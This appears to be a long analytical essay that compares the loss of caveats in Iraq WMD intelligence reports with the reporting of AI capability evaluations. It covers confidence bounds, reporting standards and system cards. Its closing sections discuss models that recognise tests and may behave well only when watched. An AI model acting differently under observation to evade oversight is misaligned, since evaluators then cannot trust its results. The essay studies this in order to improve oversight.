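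### From the secret estimate to the White Paper

The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) compares the two versions. "WMD" stands for weapons of mass destruction.

| Subject | Secret estimate | Public White Paper |
|---|---|---|
| Biological programme | "We judge that all key aspects" are active | "All key aspects" are active |
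| Chemical stocks | "little specific information", but probably at least 100 metric tons and possibly 500 | "probably has stocked a few hundred metric tons" |
| Undetected work | "We judge that we are seeing only a portion" of it | "Baghdad hides large portions of Iraq's WMD efforts" |
| Drones | Probably for biological attack, but Air Force intelligence disagrees | Probably for biological attack, according to "most analysts" |
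| Aluminium tubes | Most agencies see a nuclear purpose, but the Energy Department disagrees | Most specialists see a nuclear purpose, but "some" disagree |

The officer in charge of the White Paper told his drafters to avoid "we" because he didn't know whether it would be published in the name of the intelligence agencies or the whole government. This removed the words "we judge", which made opinions read as facts. He described the change to the committee as purely stylistic, and thought readers would understand that everything under the heading "key judgments" was a judgement. A 1998 white paper on the same subject used "we" only once but kept its hedges, with phrases such as "the evidence strongly suggests" and "Iraq could".

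Style doesn't explain all the changes. The drafters also added the words "potentially against the U.S. Homeland" to a sentence about delivering anthrax and other agents. In the secret estimate, the agencies had discussed such attacks separately and expected Iraq to attempt them only if Saddam Hussein feared for his regime's survival, or possibly for revenge. The White Paper left that discussion out, partly because the agencies had low confidence in it. A few edits added caution. For example, the drafters inserted "probably" before the list of chemical agents that Iraq was said to be making.

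The agencies had already lost some caveats while writing the estimate, so comparing these two documents would not reveal them. Both contain the statement "Baghdad has chemical and biological weapons", though it appears nowhere in the body of the estimate. Before the estimate, the agencies had written only that Iraq could have biological weapons. CIA analysts later told the committee that adding "we assess" or "we judge" would have been more accurate.

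The smallpox claim also lost its caveat in the summary. The body of the estimate gave even chances that smallpox was part of Iraq's weapons programme, "although credible evidence is limited". The summary, called the Key Judgments, gave the even chances without the caveat. Ten months before the estimate, the agencies had published a chart that rated the likelihood at 40 to 60 percent and the quality of the information as "poor". The officers responsible for the estimate said that they were short of space and expected people to read both parts. When asked whether someone who read only the summary would have been misled, a State Department analyst answered "Absolutely" and pointed out that the United States was then debating whether to vaccinate people.

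### The aluminium tubes

In 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy 60,000 tubes of high-strength aluminium. On April 10 the CIA wrote that the tubes "have little use other than for a uranium enrichment program". It thought Iraq wanted them as rotors for centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas at high speed to concentrate the isotope needed for a bomb. The Energy Department, home to the government's nuclear experts, disagreed the next day. The tubes were half the diameter of the centrifuge Iraq had tested in 1990, and the department thought they were more likely meant for a conventional weapon. By May 9 its analysts had found that the tubes matched those Iraq had used for years to make 81-millimetre rockets. Iraq still had 66,737 of those tubes in 1996.

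This objection did not reach the most senior officials for well over a year. Between July 2001 and July 2002 the CIA produced at least nine more assessments of the tubes. Most went only to senior policymakers, so analysts at other agencies couldn't see or correct them. The CIA repeatedly claimed that the tubes' dimensions matched a published centrifuge design from the 1950s, but the walls were more than three times as thick as in any of that designer's machines, and the tubes were more than twice as long. Tenet testified that he did not learn of the dispute until mid-September 2002. The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded that until then he could have given the president only the CIA's view.

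Readers of the estimate could finally see the disagreement. The Key Judgments included a sentence on the Energy Department's view of the tubes and a text box in which the State Department's intelligence bureau wrote that Iraq's activities did not "add up to a compelling case" for a revived nuclear programme. Both departments explained their arguments at length later in the document. But the phrase "most agencies believe" poorly reflected the balance of opinion. The majority on the tubes consisted of the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency and two agencies that collect signals and satellite images but don't analyse every kind of evidence. The four agencies that do were split evenly on the tubes. They were split three to one on whether Iraq had revived its nuclear programme, because the Energy Department thought it had, for reasons other than the tubes.

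The White Paper called the dissenters only "some" specialists. Officials explained that naming an agency that believed the tubes were for rockets would have shown Iraq that rockets were a plausible cover story. That was a reasonable worry, but the White Paper already said that some American specialists thought the tubes were for conventional weapons, so leaving out the names can't have protected much. The omission did keep the public from learning that the dissenters included the nuclear experts.

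By December the dissent had disappeared altogether. CIA analysts reviewed Iraq's declaration to the United Nations in a paper headed "U.S. Analysis", which criticised Iraq for not explaining tubes "we believe suitable" for centrifuges. Analysts from the State and Energy departments had helped to read the declaration but had left before the CIA wrote its conclusions, which went to the president without their review. A State Department analyst complained by email, and the complaint reached the CIA on December 23, but a week later the agency again left the dissent out of the next set of talking points.

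Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency settled most of the matter in Iraq early in 2003. They found 13,000 finished rockets and records that explained the unusually precise specifications, which the CIA had used as one of its main arguments. An Iraqi engineer had orders to improve the rocket without redesigning it, and tightening the tolerances was about the only change he could make.

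### Curveball and the mobile laboratories

In December 2000 the agencies wrote that, according to "a single source", Iraq had built seven mobile plants for making biological agents, and they said the information was unconfirmed. In October 2002 they wrote that Baghdad "has transportable facilities" for making them, and cited "multiple" sources. Some new reports had come in by then, but they were much weaker than the change in wording suggests.

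Most of the detail still came from the original source, an Iraqi engineer code-named Curveball, whose debriefings by a foreign intelligence service had produced 112 reports. A second source, a defector associated with an Iraqi exile group, had described mobile laboratories for research, not production. The estimate used his account even though the Defense Intelligence Agency had warned in May 2002 that he was making things up. The agencies also had a single report from an asylum seeker and a pair of Iraqi notes from the 1990s. Satellite images showed no mobile plants, but they did show buildings at the places Curveball had named, which analysts took as corroboration. A State Department analyst told the Senate Intelligence Committee that without Curveball, one could honestly have claimed only that Iraq had a motive for such a programme and was trying to buy parts that would support it.

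A reader's confidence should depend heavily on how many independent sources there are. Suppose, with invented figures, that an analyst thinks the laboratories are as likely to exist as not, and that a given report is three times as likely to appear if they do exist. One such report raises the probability to 75 percent. Three independent ones raise it to 96 percent, because each multiplies the odds by three. If all three come from the same man, the probability should stay close to 75 percent. Readers therefore learn very little from the phrase "multiple sources" unless they know how far the sources depend on one another.

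The President's Daily Brief, a set of short articles that the president receives each morning, made this problem worse. The Senate committee never saw the briefs because the White House refused to hand them over, but the WMD Commission, a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, saw a limited selection. Its *Case Study* (2005) found that the headlines left no room for doubt, and that some were more alarmist than the text beneath them. Daily reports on one topic also seemed to confirm each other even when they shared a source. The *Case Study* added that when a senior official asked a follow-up question, the answer usually came as another article in the Brief, so one official's questions could persuade others that a topic was important.

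The White House (2005) later defended itself by quoting the commission's statement that the president's intelligence was not "markedly different" from what Congress had received. The facts may have been similar, but the commission also called the president's daily reports "if anything, more alarmist and less nuanced" than the estimate, so the president probably got fewer caveats than Congress did.

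The most serious doubts about Curveball were about the man himself. Only one American intelligence official, a Defense Department specialist working with the CIA, had met him before the war. The specialist noticed at their one meeting that Curveball had a terrible hangover, and later heard that Curveball's foreign handlers were trying to establish whether he was who he claimed to be. On February 4, 2003, after reading a draft of Secretary of State Colin Powell's speech to the United Nations, the specialist emailed a warning against making Curveball the "backbone" of the case for the mobile laboratories. Powell used the material in his speech the next day.

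Powell had been trying to remove doubtful intelligence from the speech, but according to the WMD Commission, the doubts about Curveball never reached him. The CIA's lead analyst on Iraqi biological weapons knew about the specialist's concerns but discounted them because the specialist had not seen all the other reports. The State Department's analyst hadn't heard that Curveball might have a drinking problem. A reader who asks for every caveat can still miss the one that matters if the people asked don't know about it or don't believe it.

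### The "45 minutes" claim

Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, a group of senior officials that assesses intelligence for the government, wrote on September 9, 2002 that Iraqi chemical and biological munitions "could be with military units and ready for firing" within 45 minutes. On September 24 the government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons that replaced "could" with a firm judgement. The dossier introduced the claim with "we judge" and said that some of the weapons "are deployable within 45 minutes of an order to use them". Prime Minister Tony Blair wrote in the foreword, according to The Herald, that some weapons of mass destruction would be "ready within 45 minutes".

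The dossier did not explain which weapons the claim covered. The Acronym Institute noted that the public learned only later, during Lord Hutton's inquiry, that it concerned battlefield munitions and not long-range missiles that might reach another country. Specialists in the Defence Intelligence Staff had also objected to the strength of the wording. They wanted "intelligence suggests" instead of "we judge", according to *Iraq WMD assessments, July to September 2002* (2016), part of Sir John Chilcot's Iraq Inquiry. The dossier kept "we judge". Britain's Secret Intelligence Service later said that the report behind the claim had "come into question".

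Lord Butler's 2004 review, which the Iraq Inquiry quotes, attributes the problem largely to a change of readers rather than to careless editing. The committee had written its September assessment partly for military planners, who need to know the worst their troops might face, and "precautionary judgements" were appropriate for that purpose. The dossier then repeated these judgements in shortened form, ran points together and dropped caveats. A planner would read "could be ready within 45 minutes" as a reason to issue protective suits, but a member of the public would read it as a description of what Iraq could do. Even a word-for-word copy would have lost some of its meaning, because the new readers didn't know what the original was for.

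Butler concluded that the dossier had gone to the "outer limits of the intelligence available", though not beyond them. Blair had also told Parliament that its contents were "extensive, detailed and authoritative". According to PBS (2004), Butler said this may have reinforced the impression of firm evidence. Butler did not judge the dossier's foreword. Index on Censorship pointed out that he printed it in an appendix and invited readers to reach their own conclusions.

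Twelve years later, Chilcot's Iraq Inquiry did judge the foreword, in which Blair had written that the intelligence established "beyond doubt" that Iraq was still producing chemical and biological weapons. It found that the intelligence had not established this beyond doubt, and that the Joint Intelligence Committee should have told Blair so. The prime minister's office had asked the committee's chairman for views on the foreword and, in the inquiry's view, expected the committee to raise any concerns.

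Officials and readers also disagreed about what a summary was for. When a parliamentary committee criticised the intelligence assessments in 2003, the government replied that their Key Judgements section was "not intended to be a summary of the main facts in the paper", according to the Iraq Inquiry, but anyone short of time would have used it as one. After the Butler review, the Joint Intelligence Committee began describing the strengths and weaknesses of the intelligence in a box on the front page of each assessment. Sir John Scarlett, who chaired the committee in 2002, told the Iraq Inquiry that this let the committee make its judgements while flagging the caveats.

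### Caveats nobody wrote and caveats nobody used

The analysts never wrote down one of the caveats, so better copying would not have saved it. The American agencies worried about a vaccine institute, a castor oil plant and other Iraqi sites that could be used for medicine and industry or for a weapons programme. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee, they never raised the possibility that most or all of the activity at these sites was legitimate. Iraq had run huge vaccination campaigns in those years, but a CIA analyst knew of no attempt to check whether they could explain why the vaccine institute was so busy.

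When the agencies did admit ignorance, they worded it in a way that made Iraq look more dangerous. They said that "we are seeing only a portion" of Iraq's efforts, which assumes that there was more to see. A neutral version would have said that the analysts couldn't tell whether Iraq was hiding its programmes or had stopped them. They assumed the worse case because after the Gulf War of 1991 they had discovered a nuclear programme far larger than they had thought, and they didn't want to underestimate Iraq again. In the WMD Commission's account, they ended up demanding proof that Iraq did not have weapons, and treated evidence against their view as more deception. When Iraq said that the tubes were for rockets, they called this a cover story.

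Other caveats were in the estimate, but officials made little use of them. It included the sentence "We lack specific information on many key aspects of Iraq's WMD programs". The Vindicator's *Intelligence Report* quoted this in 2005 among the warnings that the president and his colleagues sometimes overlooked. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) found that officials had dropped expressions of uncertainty from their public statements. The Senate committee later examined those statements. According to the Arms Control Association's *Senate Committee Completes Iraq Intel Probe*, the committee's 2008 report concluded that some of the administration's claims went beyond what the agencies had told it, so the faulty estimate can't account for everything officials said.

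The estimate's length may have contributed. The WMD Commission thought its bulk discouraged people from reading past the Key Judgments and gave the impression that plenty of evidence supported them. But the length doesn't excuse anyone who missed the State Department's dissent, which was in the Key Judgments. The published record doesn't show which officials skipped the dissent and which read it but weren't persuaded.

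### Jervis's objection

The political scientist Robert Jervis, who had studied intelligence failures for the CIA, thought the inquiries expected too much of good practice. In *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010), he argued that better analysis would have made the agencies less confident but would not have changed their main conclusion. Iraq had used chemical weapons, hidden its programmes and obstructed inspectors. At the time, it seemed much more plausible that Saddam Hussein still had weapons than that he had got rid of them and was still behaving as if he had something to hide, though the second explanation was roughly correct.

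Much of the evidence supports Jervis. Several analysts told the Senate Intelligence Committee that with more time they would have improved the wording but kept their "bottom line" judgements. The WMD Commission accepted that it was reasonable to suspect Iraq, and thought that doubts would have remained even if a spy had reached one of the few advisers who knew the truth. But it believed the agencies should still have been "less wrong" and more candid about what they didn't know.

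The objection is weaker for nuclear weapons. CIA analysts called the tubes the principal part of their case that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme, and they were wrong about wall thicknesses and rocket designs that they could have checked. The State Department rejected the majority's conclusion before the war, on much the same evidence. Still, the Energy Department wrongly concluded that Iraq had revived the programme even though it was right about the tubes, so correcting that error would not necessarily have changed everyone's conclusion.

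Lower confidence can also matter when the conclusion stays the same. Suppose Iraq's history alone justified a 70 percent probability that it had biological weapons, and Curveball's reports, taken at face value, raised this to 90 percent. Without his reports, "Iraq probably has biological weapons" would still have been a correct summary of the evidence. But a leader who sees a 30 percent chance of being wrong has more reason to wait for information than one who sees a 10 percent chance, and United Nations inspectors had been back in Iraq since November 2002. Jervis doubted that more careful estimates would have prevented the war. This can't be tested now, but a caveat that would have justified three more months of inspections had some value even if leaders would have ignored it.

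### The dispute over political pressure

Three official inquiries looked for political interference and did not find it. The Senate Intelligence Committee found no evidence that officials tried to make analysts change their judgements on Iraq's weapons. The WMD Commission reported that analysts "universally asserted" that pressure had not altered their work, and the Iraq Inquiry found no evidence that the prime minister's office improperly influenced the text of the dossier.

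Critics thought these findings settled too little. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) argued that the sudden hardening of the American assessments in 2002 suggested, but did not prove, undue influence. Cirincione (2005), then at Carnegie, pointed to an account deep in the commission's own report of two CIA analysts who questioned Curveball's reliability and were removed from their positions by their managers for "causing waves". That is evidence of pressure, but the pressure came from inside the agency.

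The Senate committee's interviews contain similar hints. A rocket engineer whom CIA analysts had consulted about the tubes thought the analysts "had an agenda" and wanted a particular answer. A defence intelligence analyst said that his colleagues generally understood which assessments senior Pentagon officials would welcome, but he couldn't name one that had changed as a result. When the committee's chairman asked at a hearing whether anyone had felt pressure, a State Department analyst stood up and described an incident concerning Cuba rather than Iraq. He had proposed softer wording for an official's speech on Cuban biological weapons, including "effort" in place of "program". The official berated him and later tried to have him taken off the subject.

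The timing is also evidence against political pressure as the main cause. Curveball's reports led the agencies to raise their estimate of the biological threat in December 2000, before George W. Bush took office, and the CIA reached its view of the tubes in April 2001, well before the public argument for war. The flat statement that Iraq "has" the weapons came later, in October 2002, when everyone involved knew what the government wanted to do. Pressure may therefore explain the loss of caveats better than it explains the original mistakes. Nobody need have given an order, since people who summarise a text for a reader with known views tend to tilt it towards those views, as the students in the 1974 marijuana experiment did.

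### How far the comparison with AI companies goes

None of these inquiries dealt with AI, so any comparison is an inference, but some of the conditions are similar. Most of the evidence is secret, few outsiders can check it, and the people at the top have a stake in the answer. An AI company may have fewer internal checks than the American government had in 2002. The State and Energy departments had their own analysts and the right to record their dissent in the estimate, while nobody inside an AI company is as independent of its chief executive.

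A company, however, can rerun its tests. The analysts of 2002 couldn't order Iraq to repeat anything, and they had to wait until inspectors could visit the factory to resolve even the question of the tubes. If the tester in the invented virus test worries that one attempt per task was too few, the company can allow five and have a new score within days. Fixing this kind of problem is better than wording a caveat about it carefully, so a board that reads about weak elicitation should ask why nobody has fixed it.

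Test awareness is different, because more runs can't show whether a model behaves well only when watched. This puts the company in a position similar to that of the Iraq analysts. Analysts who took every innocent sign as deception could no longer learn from evidence. Evaluators could make the same mistake with a model, or the opposite mistake of taking 500 clean runs as proof that it behaves well unwatched. They can guard against both by writing down before the test which results would make them more suspicious and which would make them less.

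Both governments were making a case for action against Iraq, and losing the caveats mostly made the danger look greater. A company that wants to release a model usually has the opposite interest, so the worrying caveats are at risk. Inside such a company, a rule drawn directly from Iraq, such as "tone down alarming claims that lack firm evidence", could do harm. The rule would suit the company's public statements better. When a developer writes that it "cannot rule out" a dangerous ability, it is making a precautionary judgement much like the one behind the 45-minute claim, and the press can just as easily report it as a finding.

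Using Iraq as the case also limits the comparison. Investigators went through the Iraq documents line by line because the estimate had turned out to be wrong. No one has done the same for a large sample of estimates that turned out to be right, so it is unclear how often agencies lose caveats without any harm. Hindsight also makes every missing "we judge" look important. Iraq is unusual, too, because a search team later found out the truth. A company that wrongly reports that a model is below a threshold may never discover the mistake if nobody misuses the model.

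## Writing an evaluation report whose limits can be carried forward

The tester who writes the first report has to decide how much to claim, where to put the caveats, which of them matter most and what would show that the conclusion was wrong. The evidence on how well AI companies do this comes mainly from their public system cards and from reporting standards proposed by researchers.

### What sixty failures can support

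In another invented test, a company checks whether a model can break into corporate networks. Its policy calls for stronger safeguards if the model's success rate on such networks could be 20 percent or more. The model makes 60 attempts on simulated networks and fails every time. It would be far too broad to claim that the model cannot break into corporate networks, because a model that succeeds occasionally can easily fail 60 times in a row.

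Let *p* be the probability that a single attempt succeeds. If the attempts are independent, the probability that all 60 fail is (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which that probability drops to 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)⁶⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

If the true success rate were higher than 4.9 percent, 60 straight failures would happen less than one time in 20. A rate of 4.9 percent is well below the company's threshold.

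But the 60 attempts were six tries at each of ten networks. A model that misses the crucial weakness in a network on its first try may well miss it on the other five. In the extreme case, tries at the same network always agree, so six tries provide no more information than one and the test has only ten independent observations:

(1 − *p*)¹⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.259

The bound is now about 26 percent, which is above the threshold, though the model did exactly the same thing in both calculations.

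The right bound probably lies between these two. A common approximation divides the number of attempts by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of tries per task and ρ is the correlation between them. With six tries and a correlation of 0.5, the 60 attempts count as about 17, and the bound is about 16 percent. The test can't show the correlation, since 60 failures look the same whether the tries were independent or identical. The tester has to estimate it from other tests, in which the model sometimes succeeded, or report the cautious 26 percent. Testing 60 different networks once each would have been a better use of the same effort.

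The two bounds also describe different dangers. If tries are independent and each succeeds 4.9 percent of the time, an attacker who tries the same network 20 times has a 63 percent chance of getting in at least once. If every try on a given network has the same result, trying again doesn't help, but the attacker might get into as many as a quarter of networks on the first try.

Neither figure accounts for weak elicitation. In both calculations, *p* is the success rate with the prompt, tools and time limit that the tester chose. All 60 attempts used these, so the results don't show what would happen with better ones. Even 6,000 independent failures, which would lower the bound to 0.05 percent, could not rule out a 30 percent success rate for an attacker with a better prompt.

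Only a different experiment can show how much a score depends on elicitation, such as running the test again with stronger elicitation and reporting both results. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, gives an invented example. The model in the example averages 47.3 percent with standard elicitation, 52.6 percent with extra supporting software, and 63.7 percent when it also gets more resources and the best of five answers counts. A reader can see from these figures how much the tester's effort matters, and can guess that a fourth set-up might raise the score further.

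### Putting the caveats inside the claim

If the tester writes "The model failed all 60 attempts" and explains the limitations twenty pages later under "Limitations", someone summarizing the report may leave them out without deciding to, because the claim reads as complete on its own. The American estimate on Iraq lost its caveat about smallpox this way, because "credible evidence is limited" appeared only in the body.

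A narrower claim has the main limits in the same sentences as the result:

> With one prompt and no added tools, the July version of the model failed six times at each of ten simulated networks. It could still succeed on up to 26 percent of similar networks, and a skilled attacker might do better than our set-up.

A later writer can still cut "with one prompt and no added tools", much as the editors of the Iraq White Paper cut "we judge". But the writer has to do it deliberately, and a reviewer can spot that the sentence no longer matches the original. No experiment appears to have compared the two layouts in AI evaluation reports, so the advantage is plausible but unmeasured.

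Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses both layouts. Its section on misalignment makes numbered claims with the likelihood in the heading, such as "Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", so anyone who copies a heading also copies the hedge. The claim that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely, given the company's alignment assessment, starts on page 45. A reason to doubt it, "Evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe", is on page 68, in a separate list of limitations. A summary of the claims would therefore keep the word "unlikely" but could easily omit that reason.

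The evaluator METR presents its conclusions closer to the evidence behind them. In its June evaluation of Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on the model's abilities. It reported that the tasks did not provide one, and that it would need more hard tasks to set a bound by testing alone. It therefore also relied on past trends and a little information from Anthropic when it judged the model likely unable to "fully and reliably" automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. In its summary on Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) called the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 "on verifiable tasks" and gave the main evidence directly below. It also dated its observations to September 23 and pointed readers to a later assessment based on much more internal information.

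When a judgement changes, the report needs to give the reason beside it. In the summary of its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low". In the next sentence, it attributed this to greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. Without that sentence, a reader might have thought the new models had simply done worse.

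Evaluators can build some caveats into the score itself, so that nobody can repeat the score without them. OpenAI's models refuse some biological questions, which could make them look less able than they are. A commentary on the GPT-6 Astra system card, *gpt 6 astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, quotes OpenAI's solution of counting refusals as successes and calling the result a conservative upper bound. However, the commentary attributes a few of Astra's large gains to this adjustment, so someone who sees only the scores could mistake more refusals for more ability.

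### Ranking the caveats

The network test has more caveats than fit into two sentences. Evaluators can rank them by asking whether each one, if it proved serious, would change the company's plan to release the model with ordinary safeguards.

| Caveat | If it proved serious | Would the decision change? |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt, no added tools | A skilled attacker's success rate could exceed 20 percent | Yes |
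| Six tries at each of only ten networks | The upper bound is 26 percent, not 4.9 | Yes |
| Three more weeks of training since the test | The released model could be more able | Possibly, depending on the gain |
| Tested version almost never refuses | The released model is harder to misuse | No |
| No record of how long each attempt took | The cost of an attack is unclear | No |

The first two belong in the claim and the third directly after it. "Serious" has to mean as bad as the tester considers realistic, because almost any caveat would change the decision if it were as bad as anyone could imagine.

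Two caveats can also matter together when neither matters alone. If the correlation between tries is 0.5, the bound is 16 percent. If the tries are independent but a better prompt would raise the success rate by a third, the bound rises from 4.9 percent to about 6.5 percent. Both figures are below the threshold, but with both problems at once the bound would be about 21 percent, which is above it. The tester should check the most likely combinations before moving any caveat to an appendix.

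The ranking depends on the decision. If the model had crossed the threshold and the company were considering whether to delay its release, the fact that the tested version almost never refuses could become the most important caveat. Testers can't rank the caveats properly unless executives tell them which options are open and where the thresholds are. Even a good ranking may be wrong for another reader, so the full report should keep the whole list.

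Experienced managers may object, with good reason, that testers already write too many caveats. Testers may be blamed later for leaving a caveat out but risk nothing by adding one, so they add defensive warnings that bury the important one. If a report lists twelve caveats in no particular order and a hurried writer summarizing it picks two at random, the chance of including the decisive one is one in six. If the report lists only four, the chance is one in two.

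Ranking the caveats solves most of this problem, because the hurried writer no longer has to guess which ones matter most. Testers can also delete any sentence that would fit equally well into a report on any other model, such as "benchmarks may not reflect real-world use". A warning like that may protect its author, but it gives the reader no reason to doubt one conclusion more than another. Testers could use the ranking to hide an awkward caveat near the bottom, but a short reason next to each low-ranked caveat would help a reviewer challenge its placement.

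### Saying what would overturn the conclusion

Last, the tester decides which findings would overturn the claim. For the network test, the tester could write that one confirmed break-in with better tools would overturn the claim of complete failure, and that break-ins at two of ten new networks would put the measured rate at the threshold. The tester could add that the conclusion no longer applies if the company trains the model further. Then a product manager who hears months later that a customer's team has built better tools for the model will know that the old result may no longer hold.

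These conditions are most credible when the tester writes them before the test, while nobody knows which answer they will favour. In one of the STREAM standard's invented examples, a company registers in advance that a score below 60 percent, the level of human novices, would be strong evidence that a model lacks expert laboratory skills. A higher score would be only weak evidence that the model has those skills, because the questions are multiple choice and easier than real laboratory work, so it would call for more testing. Someone who read only "the cut-off is 60 percent" might assume that a score of 65 proves danger as firmly as a score of 55 rules it out.

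### STREAM and how companies measured up

STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups, which cover the threat, the construction and grading of the test, elicitation, results, comparisons with humans, and interpretation. McCaslin and colleagues developed it with feedback from 23 experts in government, industry and research. A report earns no, half or full credit on each criterion. For elicitation, a company gets half credit for listing its methods, but it needs to give much more detail for full credit, such as how it designed its prompts and how much time or text it allowed the model. A company can withhold dangerous details if it shares them with an independent body that vouches for them. For the last group of criteria, the company reports what would have overturned its conclusion, how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and whether they disagreed.

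STREAM grades only the reporting of a test, so a thorough description of a poor test can earn full marks. The first version covers benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks), and STREAM states that it is not sufficient for studies of how much a model helps human volunteers. It checks whether information is in the document, but not whether it appears in the opening summary, so a company could meet every criterion and still publish a summary without caveats.

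Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to the public reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Between them, the three reports met 16 of 23 criteria in part or in full for at least one test. None met the other seven, which included full details of elicitation and concrete conditions for overturning the conclusions. The reports generally met far fewer than 16 criteria for any single test. The o3 report met 11 of the 20 that applied to one test and 8 of the 22 that applied to another. The Opus 4 report met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and the Gemini report at most 5 of 19.

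Readers can misjudge a model's progress if a report doesn't explain how the test's format affects scores. OpenAI tested o3 and its predecessor o1 on a version of a virology troubleshooting test in which the model picks one correct answer, and both scored 59 percent. When the test's designers later used their harder version, in which the model has to find all the correct answers, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35. The easier version may have reached its ceiling. OpenAI had named the format in its report, but few readers would have known what it implied.

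All three analysts had helped write STREAM, so they were scoring companies against their own idea of good reporting, though they invited the companies to dispute the scores. The reports they scored date from spring 2025, before STREAM existed, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed. The scores therefore serve as a baseline and don't describe system cards in late 2026.

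### Evaluation Cards, decision records and NUSAP

A reader with two minutes needs something much shorter than a document that satisfies 28 criteria. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents an online tool that gathers public results and displays them in a detailed view for researchers and a plain-language view for policymakers. For each benchmark, the plain-language view has fixed fields for what the benchmark measures, its main caveat and its intended use. An empty "Main caveat" field is easier to notice than a missing paragraph, and a company could add the same fields to its board papers with almost no effort.

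However, the field describes the benchmark, not a particular run. It could include a warning that simulated networks are simpler than real ones, but not that the tester tried only one prompt in July. The tool also flags missing settings, poor documentation, results that only one party has reported, and scores that differ by more than 5 percent between sources. The last flag ignores sample size, so small tests can trigger it by chance.

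When Reuel and colleagues applied the tool to about 102,000 results, 96.5 percent of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. The median benchmark had documentation for about three of the 28 fields they checked, or 10.7 percent. That figure may be too low, because only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching entry in the database that supplies much of this information. The collection covers benchmarks of all kinds, so it provides little evidence about dangerous-capability tests specifically.

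Palia, Gully and Brooks (2026), in *The Illusion of Evaluation*, start from the decision. The three Microsoft authors propose a record that ties one version of a product and one limited claim to one decision. The writer first states the proposed action and the claim it depends on, and only then describes the evidence. A reviewer classifies the evidence as supporting the claim, partly supporting it, not supporting it, contradicting it or leaving the matter open. The record ends with a short statement in a set form, which for the network test might read:

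> For the July version, tested with one prompt and no added tools, 60 failed attempts partly support the claim that the model's success rate is below 20 percent. They do not show what a skilled attacker could achieve. The decision to release with ordinary safeguards depends on that, so we recommend repeating the test with better tools before release. This record no longer applies if the model is trained further.

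This is probably the best available format for a long reporting chain, because anyone who removes the caveat also removes the reason for the recommendation. The record must also name the person who accepts the remaining uncertainty, and it allows "not assessed" and "insufficient evidence" as answers. But the full template has 13 groups of fields for each claim, and a release can involve dozens of claims. Palia and colleagues warn that it could turn into "compliance theater" if companies reward people for filling it in. They also say nobody has yet shown that it narrows claims or changes decisions.

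A much older notation called NUSAP was designed to grade compactly how a number was produced, which none of these formats does. Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz, who studied how governments use science, set it out in *Uncertainty and Quality in Science for Policy* (1990). The letters stand for numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. In the network test, the first three would be zero, successes per attempt, and a range of up to 26 percent. The assessment is an expert's overall judgement of the figure's reliability. The pedigree grades how the figure was produced, usually from 0 to 4 on several criteria, such as how closely the thing measured matches the thing of interest and how well the method has been checked.

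Experts might give the network test a 3 for realism and a 1 for elicitation. Another test could have the same range but a much better pedigree, and a confidence interval alone would not show the difference. Jeroen van der Sluijs and colleagues later used NUSAP on environmental models and plotted each input's pedigree against its influence on the result. The inputs that needed attention were both weak and influential. Looking for such inputs is close to asking whether a caveat could change the decision. The grades are still opinions, and averaging them can hide a fatal weakness. Three 4s and a 0 average 3, even if the 0 is for elicitation. AI companies do not appear to use NUSAP in their system cards.

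### How system cards report test awareness

A caveat about test awareness is hard to write well because readers need to know both how often the model recognises a test and how this changes its behaviour. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), system cards typically report how often a model mentions in its reasoning that it may be in a test, as judged by a second model. That count misses every case in which the model recognises the test but doesn't mention it in its reasoning.

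Anthropic has put the caveat next to its alignment findings in recent summaries. In June, it wrote that Mythos 5's rates of test awareness were "significant, and not always verbalized". It also reported that Sonnet 5 mentioned significantly more often than earlier models that it was being tested. One passage of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra system card instead refers readers to the alignment section for "the limitations introduced by evaluation awareness". Someone who copies that sentence passes on that a caveat exists, but not what it is.

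The system card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9, gives a more detailed measurement. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model, but Fable has additional safeguards against misuse. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed each transcript from an automated audit of its behaviour, and a judge scored signs of test awareness from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant the awareness was connected to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 35 percent for Mythos 5.1.

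This is a much better caveat than "the model sometimes recognises tests", because it gives a rate, a definition and a comparison. However, the 43 percent refers to audit scenarios, not ordinary use, and the other 57 percent are not all free of test awareness, since scores of 2 to 5 include weak signs of it. The blogger cheema (2026), who relayed these figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on the model's behaviour. A director therefore can't tell from the 43 percent whether the alignment results are slightly too good, far too good or about right.

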